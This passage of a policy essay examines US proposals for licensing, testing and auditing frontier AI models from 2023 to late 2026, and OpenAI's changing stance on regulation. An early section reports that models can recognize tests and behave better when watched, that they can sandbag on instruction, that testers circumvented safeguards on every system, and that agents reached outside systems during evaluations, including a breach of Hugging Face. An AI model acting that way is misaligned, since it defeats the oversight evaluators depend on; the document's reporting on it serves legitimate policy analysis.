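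Refusals also complicate the count. GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of 82 runs, and Air and colleagues excluded those runs. Counting them as failures would have lowered its success rate from 33 percent to 15 percent without any change in its abilities. The AI Security Institute has found a way around the refusals of every system it has tested. This took its experts 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. An agency that counted a refusal as a pass would partly be measuring how long the testers had spent trying to get around it.

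### Tests that a model can recognize

A language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported on an attempt to train models not to break rules covertly. In their tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that recognizing a test made the models behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

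That experiment concerned behavior. Tests of capability are vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The AI Security Institute has confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to, but it has not detected one doing so without instruction. That is reassuring only to the extent that its detection methods work, and they became less accurate when the institute tried them on a larger model doing a complicated task, partly because sandbagging is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

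Testing for dangerous capabilities can also be dangerous. In 2026, developers' own agents reached external systems during evaluations. An agency that required such tests would have to make rules for conducting them safely.

### Four proposals with similar problems

Guha and colleagues found problems with licensing and also with disclosure, registration and auditing, milder policies that Congress might prefer if licensing is this hard. For each policy, they asked whether the necessary technical methods exist, whether a government could carry it out, and what the government would sacrifice by doing so.

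| Proposal | Technical problem | Problem for the government | What it might sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Officials need expertise to choose and verify it | Fairness, if it burdens some companies much more than others |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Large numbers of models, evasion, coordination between agencies | Independent evaluation |
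| Licensing | Standards are hard to set without knowing how people will use the model | Supervision and enforcement | Competition |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria can be hard to find | Keeping the auditors independent | Money, since good audits are expensive |

Guha and colleagues compared licensing tests with crash tests. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars collide, but there is no obvious equivalent of a collision for regulators to test in a general-purpose model.

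Altman did not say when a changed model would need a new license. The FDA has faced the same question with medical devices that use AI, and had approved 950 of them by August 2024. It has begun to let manufacturers describe some future changes in advance so that one approval covers them. Guha and colleagues thought this was promising for devices with a narrow purpose but doubted that it would suit frontier models. The FDA's review process would also be too slow for these models. Its median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, more than twice the time between the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

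They accepted some oversight and suggested that regulators first run pilot programs, in which companies try out new products under supervision and both sides learn what to test. They also worried that registration might hinder independent researchers, who could tell the government a good deal about these systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, when Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing, he wanted the law to make companies give independent researchers access, test their systems and disclose known risks.

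### The evaluators' reply

The AI Security Institute's work contains a good answer to Guha and colleagues, though its report was not written as one. An agency needs tests for a short list of severe harms, not for every use of a general-purpose model, and testers can specify those harms without knowing what else customers will do. The institute has also shown that a government can hire people able to run these tests. In two years it compared dozens of systems with human experts on the same problems, and it measured safeguards by the hours that skilled attackers needed to defeat them. A regulator could set a standard such as "at least seven hours of expert effort", check whether safeguards meet it, and raise it over time.

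Its tests are also more useful for ruling out a danger than for proving one. If a model cannot do the separate parts of self-replication even with expert help, that is fairly good evidence that it cannot do the whole task. This argument worked well for the models of 2023, but it applies less often as models improve. Officials must then rely on safeguards and monitoring, which are harder to judge.

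*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outside auditors examine a company's practices as well as its models, with secure access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. This approach would not reduce the cost of auditing, but auditors would report how much confidence the evidence supports, so a short audit would not have to be presented as conclusive.

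These replies are more convincing on whether dangerous capabilities can be tested for than on where to draw the line. The institute works with companies that choose to cooperate and does not have to decide which result should stop a product, but a licensing agency would. The agency could set passing scores in advance, as Altman described to Kennedy, but the results on self-replication and biology suggest that it would often choose badly. It would do better to ask for a safety case, as Marcus had proposed, and to judge each release on all the evidence.

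## What became of licenses, tests and audits after 2023

By early December 2026, Congress had not created a licensing agency for AI, and no federal law required companies to get approval before releasing a model. Companies gave models to government testers voluntarily. Illinois had made independent audits mandatory for large developers, starting in 2028. Most of the leading bills in Congress left out licenses and would instead let officials stop a dangerous model in an emergency.

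### How the license dropped out

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation on 7 September 2023, less than four months after Altman's testimony. Companies would have needed a license for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). This went well beyond Altman's proposal because it covered GPT-4, his company's flagship, and he had told Hirono that licenses were not for what existing models could do. An independent oversight body would have run the scheme and had the power to audit companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*.

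Like Altman's testimony, the framework was ambiguous between licensing and registration. At the hearing on 12 September, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal called it "a licensing regime". *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), which the law firm Akin Gump wrote for its clients, said developers would have to "register with an independent oversight body". Both descriptions were right, because the short text called for registration and then listed conditions for a license, including testing before deployment and incident reporting. It also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, presumably because Hawley feared that industry would capture it.

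There was a lot of goodwill that month. Even Nvidia's William Dally, who told the senators that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction, accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. He recalled telling Altman that mass unemployment was his nightmare, and admitted that the framework did not address it directly.

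The two senators never turned the framework into a licensing bill. The next serious attempt to have models reviewed before release came in December 2024, when Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set up a Commerce Department office to review the most capable models for dangers involving biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

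Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to submit information before deployment (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). On request, they might also have to hand over a model's code, weights and training data (PolicySoup, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Developers that ignored the program would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

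The bill would have made testing compulsory, but poor results would not have allowed the department to withhold permission, so the scheme was closer to registration than to licensing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) interpreted the bill similarly, though it called the information requirement and the penalty a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow. The department would also have had to recommend to Congress each year how to oversee advanced AI. In effect, the senators who had wanted a license in 2023 were now asking for an agency to find out what kind of oversight was needed. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill tracker, lists no later action.

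### The bills of 2026

Congress's interest grew sharply in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. Two days later, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

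The bill addresses the danger in the example Altman gave Kennedy, a model that nobody can switch off. But as introduced, it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

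Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use matters because Altman's proposal was unclear about it and Brad Smith's license to deploy did not cover it.

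Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop the training of covered models until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The initial threshold for covered models is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that, so the pause would reach models of GPT-4's generation, which Altman had wanted to leave unlicensed.

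The table compares these bills with the 2025 bill and with two proposals from companies.

| Proposal | Duty before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Take part in federal testing | None based on a poor test result |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish information and plans for managing severe risks | Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut the system down | Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
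| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Wait for a new department's rules | The new department, which would also enforce a ban on superintelligence |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Test for serious risks and publish safety plans | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint | Undergo a federal evaluation | None |

Anthropic's version of the power is narrow. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm observed that no incident the leading labs had disclosed had done that much harm. But because the test is foreseeable risk, a model might meet it before hurting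 anyone.

An emergency power is weaker than a license because officials have to discover the danger in time. But it threatens small companies less, since they would not have to wait for approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies, and that would have overridden state AI laws.

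In the November elections Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Donald Trump could still veto their bills. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which originally limited what states could require, so that it would override only weaker state laws. On 19 November Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a separate SAFE AI Act with its own emergency power, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). As of 4 December there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated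 Press, 2026).

### Tests without a passing score

In his June 2023 letter, Altman suggested that companies make voluntary commitments while Congress worked on a law. On 21 July, OpenAI and six other companies made such commitments at the White House, including a promise to have their models tested inside and outside the company before release.

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that legally required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were temporary and applied only until the Commerce Department set its own.

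This requirement was a form of registration, not a license. The general threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, so, like the licenses Altman proposed, it was aimed at the next generation of models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after the threshold was introduced.

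The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, the government testing body set up under Biden, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Part of what Altman asked for therefore exists, since outsiders with government backing examine leading models before release. But a poor test result doesn't stop a company from selling a model, as it would have under the system he described to Kennedy.

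Trump's administration came close to a stricter policy in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The order Trump signed on 2 June, however, says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, an influential adviser who had left the White House, got the proposed review period cut from 90 days to 30, a source told Axios.

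Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains how the review is supposed to work. Agencies first develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. A developer may then submit a model for evaluation. If the government designates it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, but the order sets no criteria for the choice.

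The benchmark is a capability threshold, the kind Altman told Ossoff he preferred, but it measures only skill at cyber operations. A model unusually good at designing pathogens or persuading voters, Altman's two examples, could fall below it.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". The order's text allows a developer to release a model without taking part, so the arrangement is not formally a license, but Conner may be right in practice if companies do not dare to refuse. The Decoder pointed out that the government had already shown, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, that it was willing to put pressure on an AI company. Informal pressure could delay a release as much as a license would, without giving the company a written standard or a right of appeal. However, when Conner wrote in October, the administration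 had not published the framework, and even the list of models it covered was unclear.

The most recent federal step is an accord that Trump signed in September 2026 with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, although it allows for later regulation. Trump called for "self-policing", the Associated Press reported. Altman had asked Congress for auditors and an agency that could act on their findings, but the accord does not include such an agency.

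### Who checks what in an audit

The auditors Altman described to Kennedy would have checked whether a model met stated thresholds, and their findings would have helped decide whether the company could sell it. The audits legislators have since adopted mostly check other things.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law based partly on SB 315, describes such an audit. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with safety requirements, including whether it has carried out its own safety framework, and examines its internal controls and governance. Because the audit assesses the company's conduct rather than the model's abilities, a company could pass by faithfully following a poor plan.

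The timing also differs. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 only four months after GPT-5.1, and a company working at that pace could release several models between annual audits. The auditor would then be checking decisions about models that customers were already using. That may improve the next decision, and it gives executives a reason to keep honest records, but it would not delay a dangerous release the way Altman's audit might have.

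California's legislature passed two bills about AI auditors, and by 9 September both were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief of global affairs, summarizes them. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Altman had left open who would certify that auditors were competent, and these bills begin to address that. As Lehane describes them, though, they cover who may do an audit and not Altman's concern, which was which models had to pass one.

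The idea of licensing has survived, but for auditors rather than AI models. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have required the largest developers to hire "licensed independent auditors" every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

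Two proposals from the companies come closer to Altman's original audit. Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would regularly review models as well as developers, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. OpenAI wants to add a "technical assessment" to the annual audit, with organizations certified by CAISI examining areas including security and the company's internal use of its strongest models. These assessors could find a dangerous ability, but under OpenAI's plan they would pass their findings to CAISI, which could not stop the model either.

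### OpenAI's conduct since the testimony

People have read Altman's 2023 proposal as sincere, as an attempt to burden OpenAI's competitors with rules, or as a way to get credit for inviting regulation that he did not expect to get. OpenAI's later actions are some of the best evidence of his motives, but many of them fit more than one of these explanations.

In June 2023 *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, because the danger depended on how people used them. The main document dates from September 2022, eight months before the hearing, so OpenAI was not going back on anything Altman had told the senators. The argument is also compatible with licensing only more capable models, although it sounds much like IBM's case for regulating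 uses of AI.

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act, which he considered over-regulation, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. These remarks are moderate evidence that he wanted strict rules only for models nobody had built yet, which is what he had told Hirono. They are weak evidence of bad faith, since a person can want one safety law and dislike another.

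California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, resembled parts of Altman's proposal. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would not have needed a license, and amendments in August 2024 removed the new state agency that the original bill would have created.

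OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier models, particularly those to national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would be worse. He also wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

The first reason is consistent with the testimony, since Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency and never mentioned state ones. OpenAI had recently endorsed a Senate bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. But the institute could not block a model, and no federal bill with duties like SB 1047's was close to passing. In practice, OpenAI was choosing no binding rules over state ones. The complaint about innovation is harder to reconcile with the 2023 testimony, because most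 of it would also apply to a federal law. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any specific provision, and that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The letter is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation depended on the details, and moderate evidence that the company preferred proposing rules to following them. It is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to burden small competitors, because the bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted most of them. OpenAI might still have preferred a federal law for ordinary reasons, such as having one set of rules to follow.

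In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. He was talking about federal policy, so a preference for federal over state law cannot explain his opposition. His testimony is strong evidence that he no longer wanted the license he had proposed, but not that he had never wanted it.

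OpenAI set out the new position in its blueprint of 2 June 2026, which called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. Evaluation would become mandatory once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release a model, then publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

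OpenAI's practical reason for this caution was that a new institution needs time to build skill and credibility before it takes on more duties. That is a fair point, and Blumenthal made a similar one in 2023 about agencies without scientists. It justifies delaying CAISI's power to approve models, but not ruling it out permanently.

Eight days later, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. It proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, called this a "sharply different answer". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Dario Amodei again called for the government to have this blocking power on 30 November, and raised the possibility of a 60- to 90-day wait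 before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. By then Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, was closer to Altman's 2023 testimony than OpenAI was.

This weakens the theory that licenses were a plot against competitors, because OpenAI had given up the strongest barrier while it was still one of the leaders. Compulsory evaluation could still favor large companies. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's motives were probably mixed, and that mandatory reviews might shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

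Under the blueprint, Congress would also have overridden state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states develop common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* praised California, New York and Illinois for agreeing on the main elements and warned against "chaos at the state level". OpenAI still preferred one federal standard, as it had in its letter against SB 1047, but it now treated state laws as a way to achieve one.

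On 9 September 2026 Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough now that AI was speeding up AI research. He said OpenAI would support state bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, until Congress acted. He acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of the California bills, and wrote that it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

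That is a real change of view about state law. Lehane's explanation is plausible, but he wrote less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, when the company badly needed goodwill and a law looked more likely. On federal law, he returned to much of what Altman had said in 2023. The rules would apply to a handful of rich laboratories, depend on capabilities and leave startups alone. This makes it more likely that Altman had meant those parts, though a company facing regulation anyway has good reason to help write the rules.

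Lehane also wanted common standards for when development "should slow or stop", and he expected OpenAI to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He did not say whether that included a law letting the government block OpenAI from releasing a model.
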